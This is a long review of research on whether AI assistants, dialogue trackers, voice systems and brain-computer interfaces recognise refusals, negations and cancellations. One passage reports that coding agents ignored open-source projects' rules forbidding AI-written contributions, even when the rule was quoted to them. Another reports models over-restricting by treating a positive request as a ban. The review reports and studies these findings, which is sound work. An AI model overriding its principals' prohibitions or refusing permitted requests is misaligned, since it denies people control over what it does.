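Standard training methods changed about as many answers or more, but did more damage. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model kept giving the same few replies. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, changed all of the model's answers on its training set, but fewer than half of the new ones were even the right kind of answer.

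ALiT helped much less on questions where the model's top alternative was the answer it had to avoid. After ALiT, the model changed 40.2 percent of those answers, up from 34.2 percent before training, while fine-tuning reduced the figure to 18.8 percent. The negation tests were all questions or sentences to complete, so it's unclear how much of the gain would carry over to instructions such as "don't book it".

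### Yes-or-no judgements

Recognising a refusal is often more like making a yes-or-no decision than naming a city. A model that leans towards answering yes would tend to miss refusals.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models for this kind of bias, using 14,320 prompts. For example, they asked whether it is true that someone might be at a party, given that he will probably be there. In the negated version, they asked whether the same statement is false. For each model, they calculated accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and questions whose correct answer is no, and reported the lower score.

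A coin toss would score 50 percent on this measure, and only 9 of the 29 models did better. The best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 67.5 percent. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, was right 55 percent of the time overall because it nearly always said yes, but its lower score was under 10 percent. Other models, including Claude Opus 4.7, tended to say no. Only 10 models beat chance even on the questions without negation, so negation was not the main cause of the low scores.

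Accuracy still depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the negation. It was 52.3 percent on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6 percent on matching questions with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61 points lower with "not". Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since "Is it not correct that ...?" can invite agreement. Hasan and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the models may do better in normal use.

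In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) looked for the same weakness in moral judgements. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each with a proposal to agree or disagree with. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from a permanent disability, and he has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. The proposal was either that he should rob the store or that he should not, and two longer versions also mentioned his goal of saving her.

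The researchers counted a model as endorsing the action if it agreed with a "should" proposal or disagreed with a "should not" one. A consistent model would endorse the action at about the same rate under both wordings.

| Proposal | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| They should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
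| They should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

In the robbery case, the apparent endorsement rate rose from 40 percent with "should" to 98 percent with "should not" for US commercial models, from 25 to 41 percent for Chinese commercial models, and from 52 to 100 percent for the small open models.

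Across all 14 dilemmas, the small open models disagreed with 76 percent of the "should" proposals and 77 percent of the "should not" proposals. They gave nearly the same reply to both, which is a serious failure to handle negation. But the scoring counted disagreement with a "should not" proposal as endorsement of the action, so the figures above do not show that the models approved of robbery.

Elkins and Chun checked their measure by having people read 198 of the responses. The measure had counted 102 of these as endorsements, but 39 were not, and 25 of those 39 included an explanation against the action. After correcting for these errors, they estimated that the real endorsement rate across all models was 34 percent for "should" and 26 percent for "should not", so the rise under simple negation disappeared.

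The models also had to give their verdict before their reasons, which may have made them less consistent. The one direct comparison suggests that thinking first helps: Grok 4.1's endorsement rate varied by an average of 47 points across the four wordings without reasoning and 20 points with it.

### "Don't" as an instruction

None of these tests shows that a model would misread "no, don't send it". "What is not the capital of Spain?" is so strange that a person might take it for a typing error, and answering it well requires thinking of another city. A refusal is ordinary, its meaning is usually obvious from the conversation, and the assistant can comply by doing nothing. Elkins and Chun say they did not test whether models obey instructions. Tests of intent encoders, which sort users' requests by purpose, are more relevant, as are tests that word the same instruction positively and negatively.

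In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), Zhan, Hu and colleagues tested instructions about the length of an answer. "Answer using exactly eight words" and "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" mean the same thing, but eleven models complied with the positive form 49.5 percent of the time and the "do not" form 39.0 percent of the time. They complied least often, 28.9 percent of the time, with a third form, "Avoid using any number of words other than eight."

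Negative wording explains only part of this. Across nine models, compliance was 54.9 percent with the original instruction, 36.7 percent with a positive sentence that put the number at the end, and 33.8 percent with "avoid". Word order therefore lowered compliance nearly as much as "avoid" did. The double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" worked as well as the plain instruction. In another test, which asked for output in a strict data format, compliance was low with every wording but highest with "avoid".

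In some errors, models showed too much restraint, in effect treating a request as a ban. In a test that required a certain keyword exactly once, models left it out of 23 percent of replies when the instruction was positive and 59 percent when it used "avoid".

A language model is more likely to break a ban on a word when that word is the obvious answer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, 2,500 prompts with a predictable one-word answer and told it not to use that word. For example, it had to complete "Spill the ..." without using "beans". Rana first measured how likely the model was to give each word without the ban. The banned word appeared in 5 percent of replies when that probability was below 20 percent, and in 44 percent when it was 80 percent or more.

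Naming the forbidden word in the instruction sometimes made the model more likely to use it. This happened in 27 percent of the prompts where the model broke the ban and 13 percent of those where it complied, so it can't account for most failures. Rana says the other failures occur because the final layers don't suppress the word, much like the weak correction in the question tests.

A similar pattern appears when models write code. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed more than 99 percent of instructions that matched their usual way of writing code, and compliance dropped by 9.3 percentage points for instructions that went against it. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", but doesn't test this directly.

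A model's handling of "not" would be hard to test with real instructions, because people seldom forbid things the model wasn't going to do anyway. A prohibition nearly always goes against the model's default behaviour, so it would be harder to follow than a typical request even if the model handled "don't" perfectly. The user is no better off either way, but someone trying to fix the model needs to know whether to work on negation or on overriding defaults.

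Tests of coding agents provide some evidence from longer tasks. Many software projects keep instructions for these agents in a file called AGENTS.md. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) compares several ways of wording the same policy. In one experiment, two of the four combinations of agent and model followed prohibitions significantly less often than direct positive instructions. One of the two used Claude Sonnet 5.

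In Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, compliance was also lower for conditional instructions (64.2 percent) than for direct ones (78.0 percent). A standing limit such as "don't send anything until I say so" combines a prohibition with a condition, so it may be especially difficult to follow.

The gap was starker in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), which tested four agents on open-source projects' rules about AI-written code. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but never followed rules that required them to refuse the work or hand it over. Much of this was because they opened the file containing the rules in only 12 of 347 runs. Yet even when the researchers quoted the prohibition to them, three agents never refused, and the fourth, running GPT-5.5, refused 10 percent of the time. Refusing would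 have meant going against what the user had just asked for, which is harder than honouring the user's own "no".

Models can also become less likely to follow a prohibition as a conversation gets longer, even if it remains in the text they read. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), models read eight formatting rules at the start of a debugging session. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73 percent at the fifth turn to 33 percent at the sixteenth.

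Two of the other three models with results for each rule showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B kept to nearly all the rules throughout. The rules may have differed because every reply with an incident number gives the model another example to copy, while a reply without bullet points contains no reminder of the ban. Models are also less inclined to use bullet points than to finish a task, and Gamage did not test whether compliance with a ban on sending email would decline at the same rate. Repeating the rules before the point where compliance usually broke down restored it.

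## Dialogue data: refusals, cancellations and changes of mind

Nearly all the controlled tests used an explicit negative word such as "not" or "avoid", but people often refuse without one. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk, have found that speakers tend to delay a refusal, soften it or leave it implied. Someone who doesn't want to come to dinner, for example, is more likely to say "oh, I've got such an early start" than "no". Anita Pomerantz described this pattern for disagreements in 1984, and Celia Kitzinger and Hannah Frith applied it to refusals of sex in 1999.

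### How people say no

People often answer yes-or-no questions indirectly. Louis, Roth and Radlinski (2020), in *I'd rather just go to bed*, cite earlier research in which indirect answers made up 13 percent of answers in face-to-face and telephone conversations, and 27 percent in a task where one person instructed another. They also found 6,327 yes-or-no questions in film dialogue, only 53 percent of which got a direct answer. People answer indirectly to be polite, to answer a likely follow-up question, or to explain a "no".

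Louis and colleagues collected 34,268 indirect answers in a dataset called Circa. One group of crowd workers wrote questions for ten everyday situations, such as a friend visiting from out of town. A second group answered them without using "yes", "no" or similar words. For each answer, five more people judged how the person asking would take it. All five agreed on the category for only 49 percent of the answers, so some of these replies are ambiguous even to people.

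The researchers trained several versions of BERT, an early language model, to sort the answers. The table gives results for the most accurate version. The F1 score for each category combines the share of its answers that the model found with the share of the model's guesses at that category that were right. A perfect score is 100.

| Meaning of the answer | Answers in Circa | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
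| Yes | 14,504 | 89.8 |
| No | 10,829 | 86.6 |
| Yes, on some condition | 2,583 | 89.8 |
| Probably yes | 1,244 | 51.8 |
| Probably no | 1,160 | 18.0 |
| In the middle | 638 | 41.3 |

The model recognised a definite "no" almost as well as a definite "yes". It did very badly on "probably no", as when someone invited to go fishing replies "It's supposed to rain". But it labelled 69 percent of those answers "no", and an assistant that isn't sure of a "yes" should usually hold back anyway, so the low score matters less than it seems to.

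The model often needed the question as well as the answer. "I have plenty of energy" is a refusal if the question was "Do you need a nap?", but a version of the model given only the answer classified it as "yes". With categories such as "no" and "probably no" merged, adding the question raised accuracy from 82 to 88 percent. Accuracy could also fall to about 82 percent in a situation that was not in the training data. Models have improved greatly since 2020, so these scores are out of date, but users still phrase refusals this way. The labelling rules in *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (2023) include the example of "It's ten thirty in the morning" as a reply to "Can I at least have a drink?", which should be labelled "no".

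A "no" can also be misleading. In *New Semantic Task for the French Spoken Language Understanding MEDIA Benchmark*, Alavoine, Laperrière and colleagues (2024) labelled the purpose of what callers said in 1,258 recorded hotel-booking calls, in which a person played the automated system. Their guidelines class both *c'est sans importance* ("it doesn't matter"), which doesn't contain *non*, and *non c'est parfait* ("no, it's perfect") as negative answers. A caller might say the second when asked whether she would like to change anything. She is declining the change and is happy with the booking, so cancelling it would be a bad mistake.

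Some of the labels show that a system needs to know more than whether the user objected. *Non à Marseille* ("no, in Marseille") counts as both a negative answer and a booking request, because the caller rejects one city and supplies another. *C'est trop cher* ("it's too expensive") counts only as a booking request, since the caller presumably wants a cheaper room. But the caller is still refusing the room on offer, and a system given only the label "booking" could book it. One example of a cancellation begins with "OK": *ok bon ben je réserve pas de chambre alors* ("OK, well, I won't book a room then").

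Alavoine and colleagues found only 48 cancellations in these calls, compared with 7,369 utterances about booking. To speed up the labelling, they trained a group of three classifiers on 1,240 hand-labelled utterances, 15 of them cancellations. The group got every label right on 92.5 percent of the test utterances. But with each kind of label weighted equally, it found only 61 percent of the cases on average, and it mostly missed the rare kinds. The test contained only one cancellation, so the 92.5 percent figure is practically no evidence of whether the classifiers would detect cancellations.

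### Keeping track of what the user took back

After recognising a retraction, the system must also remove whatever the user has taken back. Before large language models, most booking systems kept a form with one field, or slot, for each detail of the task. Updating the form after each message is called dialogue state tracking.

*Dialogue State Tracking with Multi-Level Fusion of Predicted Dialogue States and Conversations* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from restaurant booking. A user asks for somewhere to eat in the centre, and the system suggests the Rice House. He asks for a table for nine, but the restaurant can't take that many, so he asks for another restaurant. The system suggests Tang and he accepts. The form should change as follows.

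| After the user has | Area | People | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for somewhere in the centre | Centre | (empty) | (empty) |
| Accepted the Rice House for nine | Centre | 9 | Rice House |
| Asked for a different restaurant | Centre | 9 | (empty) |
| Accepted Tang | Centre | 9 | Tang |

In the third row, the system has to delete one detail and keep the other two. The user never says "forget the Rice House", so the system must infer the deletion from his request for somewhere else. When he then asks for a taxi to "the restaurant", the system has to copy the name from one part of the form to another. If the form still listed the Rice House, the taxi would go to the wrong place.

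Kim, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory*, made deletion an explicit operation. Their tracker, SOM-DST, reads the latest exchange, the one before it and the current form. For each of 30 slots, it either carries over the existing value, deletes it, marks that the user doesn't care (any price will do, for example) or updates it. A second component then writes new values only for the slots that need updating.

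They tested it on MultiWOZ 2.1, a collection of about 10,000 dialogues about restaurants, hotels, trains and similar services.

| Operation | Times needed in the test | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Carry over | 212,297 | 98.66 |
| Update | 8,399 | 80.10 |
| Don't care | 235 | 32.51 |
| Delete | 109 | 2.86 |

SOM-DST almost never handled a deletion correctly, yet it set a record for trackers that don't rely on a fixed list of possible values. It scored 53.01 percent on the standard measure, the share of turns after which every slot was right. Only about one operation in 2,000 was a deletion, so failing at them barely affected the score. When Kim and colleagues removed the delete operation, the score fell by 0.38 points.

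A researcher trying to top the leaderboard therefore had little reason to work on deletions. For a user, a missed deletion can have lasting effects, because the tracker starts each turn from the form it produced on the last one. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy rose to 81 percent when they gave the tracker the correct form each time, which suggests that many of its errors were carried over from earlier turns. A later request sometimes corrects the mistake, as in the restaurant example, where "Tang" would overwrite "Rice House" even if the tracker had failed to delete it. But when a user drops a plan without replacing it, there is no new value to overwrite the old one.

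To test deletions, Zhou, Wu and colleagues took MultiWOZ dialogues in which a value should disappear and swapped in other names and details to make 800 test dialogues. They counted how often each version of their tracker emptied the slot at the right moment. The basic version, which read the conversation but not the forms it had filled in earlier, succeeded 2.84 percent of the time. The best version, which also read those forms and learned how much weight to give them, succeeded 25.22 percent of the time.

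A tracker can presumably remove a value more easily if it can see that the value is there. Still, the best version failed on three quarters of the deletions, even though it got the whole form right on 59 percent of turns in the ordinary test, a record at the time. The ordinary test could mislead a designer choosing between the two intermediate versions. One was slightly better at deletions (23.98 percent against 22.87) but two points worse overall, which Zhou, Wu and colleagues attribute partly to how rarely deletions occur in MultiWOZ. The 800 dialogues were variations on a smaller set, so they covered fewer ways of changing one's mind than one would expect from their number.

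Some systems from this period could not cancel a task at all. *Converse* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a Salesforce toolkit for building customer-service chatbots, and lists cancelling a task among the things the toolkit can't do. In the paper's example, a customer asks about an order and the bot asks for her email address. She replies "I don't want to check order status anymore", and the bot apologises for not recognising her email address and asks for her zip code.

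The bot's design explains this odd reply. Xie and colleagues represent a task as a tree of details to collect, and the bot works through the tree until it has enough. It can identify a customer by email address or zip code, so when it found no email address in her message, it moved on to the zip code. Each step in the tree is either finished or unfinished, with no way to mark it as abandoned. The bot lets customers switch to another task but then returns to the first one, so changing the subject would only have postponed the questions about her order.

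Current assistants based on large language models can reread the conversation at each turn and don't need a separate delete operation, so they are unlikely to fail on 97 percent of deletions. Rereading doesn't guarantee success, though, since the version of the tracker with the 2.84 percent success rate also had the whole conversation as input.

### Too few refusals to learn from

Deletions and cancellations are rare partly because of how researchers build datasets. Participants in a made-up booking usually have a goal to complete, and they have no reason to lose interest halfway through.

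Negation in general is also scarce in the datasets researchers used to train and test language systems. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, searched eight widely used datasets for negation, including prefixes (as in "unhappy") and verbs such as "deny". In seven of them, between 0.8 and 16 percent of sentences contained a negation, compared with 22.6 to 29.9 percent in general English. The exception, at 26.2 percent, was a set of 804 sentences for working out what pronouns refer to.

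Many of these negations did not affect the right answer. The researchers checked by hand whether removing a negation would change the answer. In a dataset about whether two questions mean the same thing, removing the negation made no difference in 97.4 percent of the cases they examined. The figure was 63 percent for film reviews and 45.1 percent for a set of common-sense questions. A model could therefore ignore most of the negations in some of these datasets and still score well.

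Hossain and colleagues tested RoBERTa, one of the leading models of the time. One task was to decide whether a passage answers a question. RoBERTa's F1 score was 0.93 on cases without negation and 0.91 on cases with it, but only 0.67 on cases where the negation affected the answer. The 0.91 score concealed this problem because many of the negations were irrelevant to the answer.

Adding more examples may not fully solve the problem. More than half of the negations in the common-sense questions affected the answer, compared with under 3 percent in the pairs of questions. Yet when the negation mattered, RoBERTa's score fell by a similar proportion in both (24 and 21 percent). Today's models also learn from far more text than these datasets contain, so a shortage of negation in the datasets probably affects their training less. The shortage still matters for testing, because a benchmark with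 hardly any refusals can't show whether a model misses them.

### Telling a refusal from a hint

A system trained to recognize refusals may also find them in messages that contain none. In *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024) found this problem in intent encoders, which many customer-service systems use to sort messages. An encoder turns a message into a long list of numbers, and messages with similar purposes should get similar lists. The system can then compare a new message's list with the lists for descriptions or examples of each purpose, such as "order food" or "cancel order", and choose the closest.

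For each purpose, the researchers had GPT-4 write negated requests, such as "I don't want to order pizza", and implied requests, such as "I am really hungry". They then checked whether each encoder placed a direct request, such as "I want to order a pizza", closer to the implied request than to the negated one. The best of the four encoders on this measure, a model called paraphrase, did so 3.9 percent of the time.

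This is somewhat reasonable, since both sentences are about ordering pizza and share most of their words. An encoder that groups messages by topic would do the same. But a system that acts on the closest match needs to detect whether the user wants the pizza.

In a second, more direct test, the encoder had to match each message to either the purpose or its negation. The researchers also tried to improve an encoder called instructor-large by training it further on examples written by another language model. The table shows the share of messages it matched correctly on the data they used to choose between training mixes.

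| Further training | Direct requests | Implied requests | Negated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 73.2% | 78.9% |
| All kinds of generated example | 73.9% | 35.8% | 90.7% |
| Best mix | 93.9% | 73.9% | 82.3% |

Training on every kind of example reduced missed refusals by more than half, but the encoder then mistook nearly two thirds of the hints for refusals. The best mix, which left out three of the prompts used to generate examples, avoided this problem and still improved results slightly on negated requests. On separate test data, the encoder trained on this mix matched 83.1 percent of negated requests correctly, up from 79.4 percent, while its accuracy on implied requests barely changed.

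Zhang and colleagues ranked the mixes by their results across all the tests, which is sensible for choosing a general-purpose encoder, but a designer worried about missed refusals might choose differently. If a system receives equal numbers of negated and implied requests, then for every 100 of each, training on all the examples leads to 8.4 fewer missed refusals but 38.1 more missed requests than the best mix. Training on all the examples is therefore the better choice if a missed refusal is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a missed request. With nine implied requests for every negated one, this threshold rises to about 41, and direct requests would raise it further.

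The designer could probably do even better by keeping the best mix and raising the decision threshold, because the test counts a message as a request if it is even slightly closer to "order food" than to the negation.

Some of the errors also come from flaws in the test. People who checked a sample of the messages judged that 9 of the 59 negated requests still conveyed the original purpose, and that 7 of the 59 implied requests did not.

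### Telling "stop" from "mm-hm"

In speech, a user can refuse while the assistant is still talking. Older voice assistants waited for the user to finish, replied, and then listened again. Newer ones can be full-duplex, meaning they listen while they speak. Full-duplex assistants have to distinguish an interruption from a backchannel, a sound such as "mm-hm" that a listener makes to encourage the speaker to carry on.

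An assistant that talks over a real interruption has missed a refusal, because the user wanted it to stop. One that breaks off at a backchannel such as "mm-hm" has missed a request, because the user wanted to hear the rest. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately. It played 200 computer-generated interruptions and 99 backchannels to five systems and used a language model to classify what each system said next.

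| System | Talked on after an interruption | Did not carry on after a backchannel | Average time to fall silent when interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 10% | 30% | 0.23 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 12% | 20% | 1.42 s |
| Moshi | 26% | 94% | 1.16 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 55% | 7% | 2.20 s |
| Nova Sonic | 71% | 2% | 2.25 s |

Four of the five systems show a clear trade-off. Amazon's Nova Sonic was hardly ever disrupted by an "mm-hm", but it talked through most interruptions. OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime did the reverse. Moshi, an open model, made both kinds of error more often than GPT-4o Realtime and Freeze-Omni did, so missing more refusals does not always mean missing fewer requests.

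GPT-4o Realtime stopped speaking about a fifth of a second after the user made a sound, whether it was an interruption or an "mm-hm", and usually resumed if it was an "mm-hm". Stopping before interpreting the sound makes sense when a pause does so little harm, and it would be even more useful if the assistant were about to send an email.

The same sensitivity was a problem when the speech wasn't meant for the assistant. GPT-4o Realtime responded to 91 percent of remarks that the user addressed to someone else and 93 percent of background speech from another person. Nova Sonic responded to 10 percent and 1 percent. These replies are also missed refusals, since the user hadn't asked for anything. A system that stops readily for any voice may also follow instructions from any voice, so a designer would want to set separate thresholds for stopping and for following instructions.

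All five systems date from 2024 or 2025, and much better voice models now exist. The interruptions were new requests, like "Wait, I want to ...". A bare "stop" is about as short as "mm-hm", so a system that relied on length to tell them apart might miss it more often. Real conversations are also noisier. *FD-Bench* (Peng, Chao and colleagues, 2025) tested three open systems with 1,200 simulated interruptions and found that all of them sometimes failed to respond when there were frequent interruptions or background noise.

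*An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent voice system that makes the decision to stop explicit. Every 80 milliseconds, the system chooses what to do next. While speaking, it can continue, pause briefly or give up its turn. While silent, it can only stay silent or start speaking, and ordinary software prevents any other choice. Among the open systems in the paper's comparison, this one was the least likely to start talking when the user had only paused.

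In a system such as Moshi, by contrast, turn-taking is implicit in the stream of sound the model generates, and Chen and colleagues note that there is no separate decision to inspect or constrain. If giving up the turn is an option with its own probability, an engineer can make the system yield more readily, which amounts to choosing a cost ratio for interruptions.

A voice assistant can stop talking when interrupted and still fail to take in what the user said. In *EchoChain*, Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voice assistants revise a task correctly after an interruption. They used language models to write conversations that responded to what the assistant said, converted the user's side to speech, and interrupted the assistant at a fixed point after it started talking. No system passed more than half of the cases.

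They describe three common failures. In one, contextual inertia, the assistant acknowledges the interruption but carries on as before. For example, a user says she can't have caffeine, and the assistant accepts this but then recommends a caffeinated drink. This is a missed refusal that sounds like compliance, and the assistant would pass a test that checked only whether it stopped and replied.

In interruption amnesia, an assistant loses an earlier instruction after an interruption. One assistant had been giving times in two time zones, as the user wanted, but silently went back to one after the next interruption. A standing limit such as "don't book anything yet" could presumably be lost the same way, even if the context has not been compacted.

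Objective displacement is the opposite problem, in which the assistant responds to the interruption and drops the original task. For example, a user asked for a comparison of regulations, then asked the assistant to flag one more item, and never got the comparison. This is a missed request because the assistant treated an addition as a cancellation.

Modi and colleagues reran 48 conversations without the interruptions to see how much they had contributed to the failures. Failures across the four models fell from 92 to 55, so the interruptions made the task harder, but the models still failed about 60% as often without them.

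The figures probably exaggerate both the overall failure rate and the effect of interrupting. The benchmark kept conversations in which at least one model seemed to have failed after an interruption, then replayed them to the others. Those conversations are harder than average, so a pass rate below 50 percent doesn't mean that voice assistants mishandle half of all interruptions. If the 48 reruns came from the same pool, some of the original failures were also due to chance, and rerunning those conversations with the interruptions left in would still have produced fewer failures.

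## Experiments with brain-computer interfaces

A person who can't speak or move can't interrupt an assistant by saying "wait". If she uses a brain-computer interface (BCI), the device has to detect her refusals in her brain signals. She may want to answer "no" to a question, want nothing at all, or want to undo something the device has just done. A device can detect one of these without detecting the others. For example, a decoder that reliably tells "yes" from "no" might still produce answers while its user is asleep.

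### Answering "no"

Many yes-or-no decoders use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers ask people questions with known answers, label each stretch of signal "yes" or "no", and train a classifier on the labelled examples. They then measure how often it labels new examples correctly. With equal numbers of each answer, guessing would score 50 percent.

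Choi and Kim (2019), in *Covert Intention to Answer “Yes” or “No” Can Be Decoded*, tested 23 healthy students in South Korea. The students silently answered questions whose last word determined the answer, such as "Is your job a student?" or "Is your job a teacher?" The researchers divided the electrode recordings into slices by time and frequency. In each slice, they looked for weighted combinations of electrodes whose activity varied a lot for one answer and little for the other. They decoded the answers with 81 percent accuracy using the best slice, about a second after the last word, and with 86 percent accuracy using the best three combined.

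That figure may be slightly too high, because Choi and Kim picked the three slices for their accuracy on the same recordings. It is also unclear what the classifier detected. Every question whose answer was "no" contained something false about the student, and one of the useful slices came 200 to 400 milliseconds after the false word, when the brain may have been reacting to the error. The Korean word for "no" is also longer than the word for "yes", which could make it harder to hold in mind. Someone turning down a glass of water hasn't read anything false, so the classifier might not recognise her answer. Choi and Kim say researchers still need to test questions about desires and preferences.

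In *Semantic Classical Conditioning and Brain-Computer Interface Control* (2013), Ruf, De Massari and colleagues tried to make the two answers easier to tell apart. They hoped to help people in the completely locked-in state, who can't move even their eyes. One hypothesis is that these people gradually stop forming deliberate intentions because their intentions no longer have an effect. The researchers therefore used conditioning, which needs less deliberate effort.

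Healthy volunteers listened to true and false statements and thought "yes" or "no" after each. A burst of noise followed each true statement, and a louder, harsher burst followed each false one. The researchers sometimes left out the noise to see whether the brain had learned a distinct response to each kind of statement. They also compared each answer with a baseline, the two seconds before the statement. A second experiment tried longer noises, noises participants had chosen as the most unpleasant, and no noise at all.

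| Group | Participants | "Yes" against "no" | "Yes" against baseline | "No" against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 14 | 50.5% | 65.4% | 68.8% |
| Longer noises | 6 | 50.0% | 58.9% | 61.3% |
| Most unpleasant noise | 6 | 52.9% | 56.1% | 62.7% |
| No noises | 6 | 48.6% | 57.4% | 58.1% |

The classifier couldn't distinguish "yes" from "no" in any group. It could often detect a change from the baseline, but part of that change may have come from the person having just heard a sentence. A device might therefore detect that the user had answered but not whether the answer was "yes" or "no", so the 68.8 percent in the last column doesn't mean that it would recognise two thirds of refusals.

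In the first experiment, Ruf and colleagues found that responses to "yes" and "no" differed when they averaged the signals over many statements. This result is useful for studying the brain, but of little help to someone who wants to answer one question.

In *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024) gave users a different task for each answer. The user wears headphones and hears a voice alternate between "yes" in her right ear and "no" in her left. A few words last slightly longer. To answer "no", she concentrates on her left ear and counts the longer words. Attention changes the brain's response to a sound, so the decoder can detect which ear she was listening to. An answer takes 18 seconds, or up to 36 for patients who need a slower pace.

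Eighteen healthy people averaged 86 percent accuracy over 50 questions each, and all but one did better than chance. The researchers found no significant difference between responses to the "yes" and "no" sounds. An advantage of the design is that both answers take the same effort. If "yes" required concentration and "no" required none, a tired user who wanted to say yes would appear to be refusing.

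The interface worked much less well for seven people with severe paralysis. Two of them, both with ALS, scored 30 out of 30, but the other five did no better than chance during the session. All seven could still communicate in other ways and could hear at least some of the longer words. Reanalysing the recordings raised one of the five people's scores to 87 percent, but it fell to 63 percent after the researchers removed signals from sources such as eye movements, so the decoder may have relied partly on that person's eye movements.

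The two perfect scores are based on the classifier's output rather than the answers the device announced. After the tenth answer, a fault made the device announce answers unrelated to the brain signals, though the classifier still worked. A real user would have heard the device misreport her wishes.

### The 70 percent figure for completely locked-in patients

None of those seven patients was completely locked in. Papers have often cited an accuracy of 70 percent for people who are. The figure comes from a 2017 study in *PLOS Biology* by Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues, who used infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brain. A published reanalysis disputed the result, and the journal retracted the study in 2019. Séguin and colleagues say that another 2017 study's claim to have restored communication with such patients also remains controversial.

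*A 20-Questions-Based Binary Spelling Interface for Communication Systems* (Tonin, Birbaumer and Chaudhary, 2018) describes a system for patients whose answers a brain-computer interface often misreads. The patient thinks of a sentence from a stored list, and the system asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find it. Each answer raises or lowers the score of every sentence on the list, so one misread answer doesn't rule out the right sentence.

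In simulations with 70 percent accuracy on each answer, the right sentence was among the system's top three guesses only 40 percent of the time. At about 20 seconds per answer, 20 questions would take nearly seven minutes. The only people who used the system were healthy visitors to a website, so its results provide no evidence that completely locked-in patients can answer at all.

Even if a device's true accuracy is 70 percent, that is too low for acting on a single answer when a mistake is serious. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and that a missed refusal is 20 times as bad as a missed request. The device should then act only if the probability that the patient means "yes" is at least 95.2 percent. One decoded "yes" raises that probability to only 70 percent. If the device repeats the question and the errors are independent, it needs four more "yes" results than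 "no" results, which brings the probability to 96.7 percent. The errors might not be independent, since a patient who has fallen asleep may produce several wrong answers in a row.

Better evidence comes from a later patient with an electrode implant, whose case Séguin and colleagues summarise. He was completely locked in before the surgery. After three months of training to control his brain activity, he reached 86.6 percent accuracy over 5,700 trials. He could sometimes spell at about one letter a minute and produced intelligible sentences on 44 of 107 days. Two of the implant researchers, Chaudhary and Niels Birbaumer, also co-wrote the retracted study, so a replication by another group would be valuable. Since his control varied from day to day, it would also make sense to ask such a patient several questions with known answers before relying on answers to other questions.

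A decoder can also fail because the patient has no answer to give. In *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome*, Gobert, Merida and colleagues (2025) examined two men with end-stage ALS who had lost the eye movements they used to communicate. One man's brain initially responded differently when the researchers told him to count unusual tones, a sign that he was following the instruction. A year later this difference had disappeared, and he had twice failed to control an auditory yes-or-no interface. The other man failed his only test.

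Both men also had shrunken brains, very low brain metabolism and abnormal patterns of wakefulness. Gobert and colleagues suggest that ALS can end in a loss of consciousness, so some patients whom doctors consider locked in may not be aware. They acknowledge that no existing test can prove that someone is unaware, and two cases can't show how common such a loss of consciousness is.

In both cases, the decoder scored above chance on its training data during calibration, probably because it had learned patterns in the noise, but did no better than chance in live use. The researchers also calculated that a score of 70 percent on 20 questions would be consistent with guessing.

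Doctors hope to use these interfaces to ask patients whether they are in pain and whether they want to continue life support. Neither "yes" nor "no" is a safe default for the second question, because a wrong answer could end or prolong a life against the patient's wishes. A device for this purpose should be able to report that it has no reliable answer.

### When the user wants nothing

A decoder that always has to choose a command will issue commands even when the user is resting. Suppose a speller compares the user's brain signal with the one it expects for each of 32 keys and types the closest match. When the user looks out of the window, the speller still types the closest match, even though no key matches well. Engineers call this the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold.

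The speller in *Asynchronous non-invasive high-speed BCI speller with robust non-control state detection* avoids selecting a key when the user isn't looking at one. Each key flickers in its own random pattern. When the user looks at a key, the visual part of her brain responds to that pattern, and the software estimates the pattern from her EEG. It selects a key only when the estimate matches the key's pattern too closely for coincidence to be likely. To set the threshold, the researchers had each person look away from the screen for two minutes and made the threshold strict enough to exclude every match that occurred during that time.

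They then tested ten healthy people for four minutes each while the screen was covered or the participants looked away or closed their eyes. The speller made three false selections in 40 minutes, or 4.5 an hour, and it never failed to detect that someone was trying to type. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 an hour.

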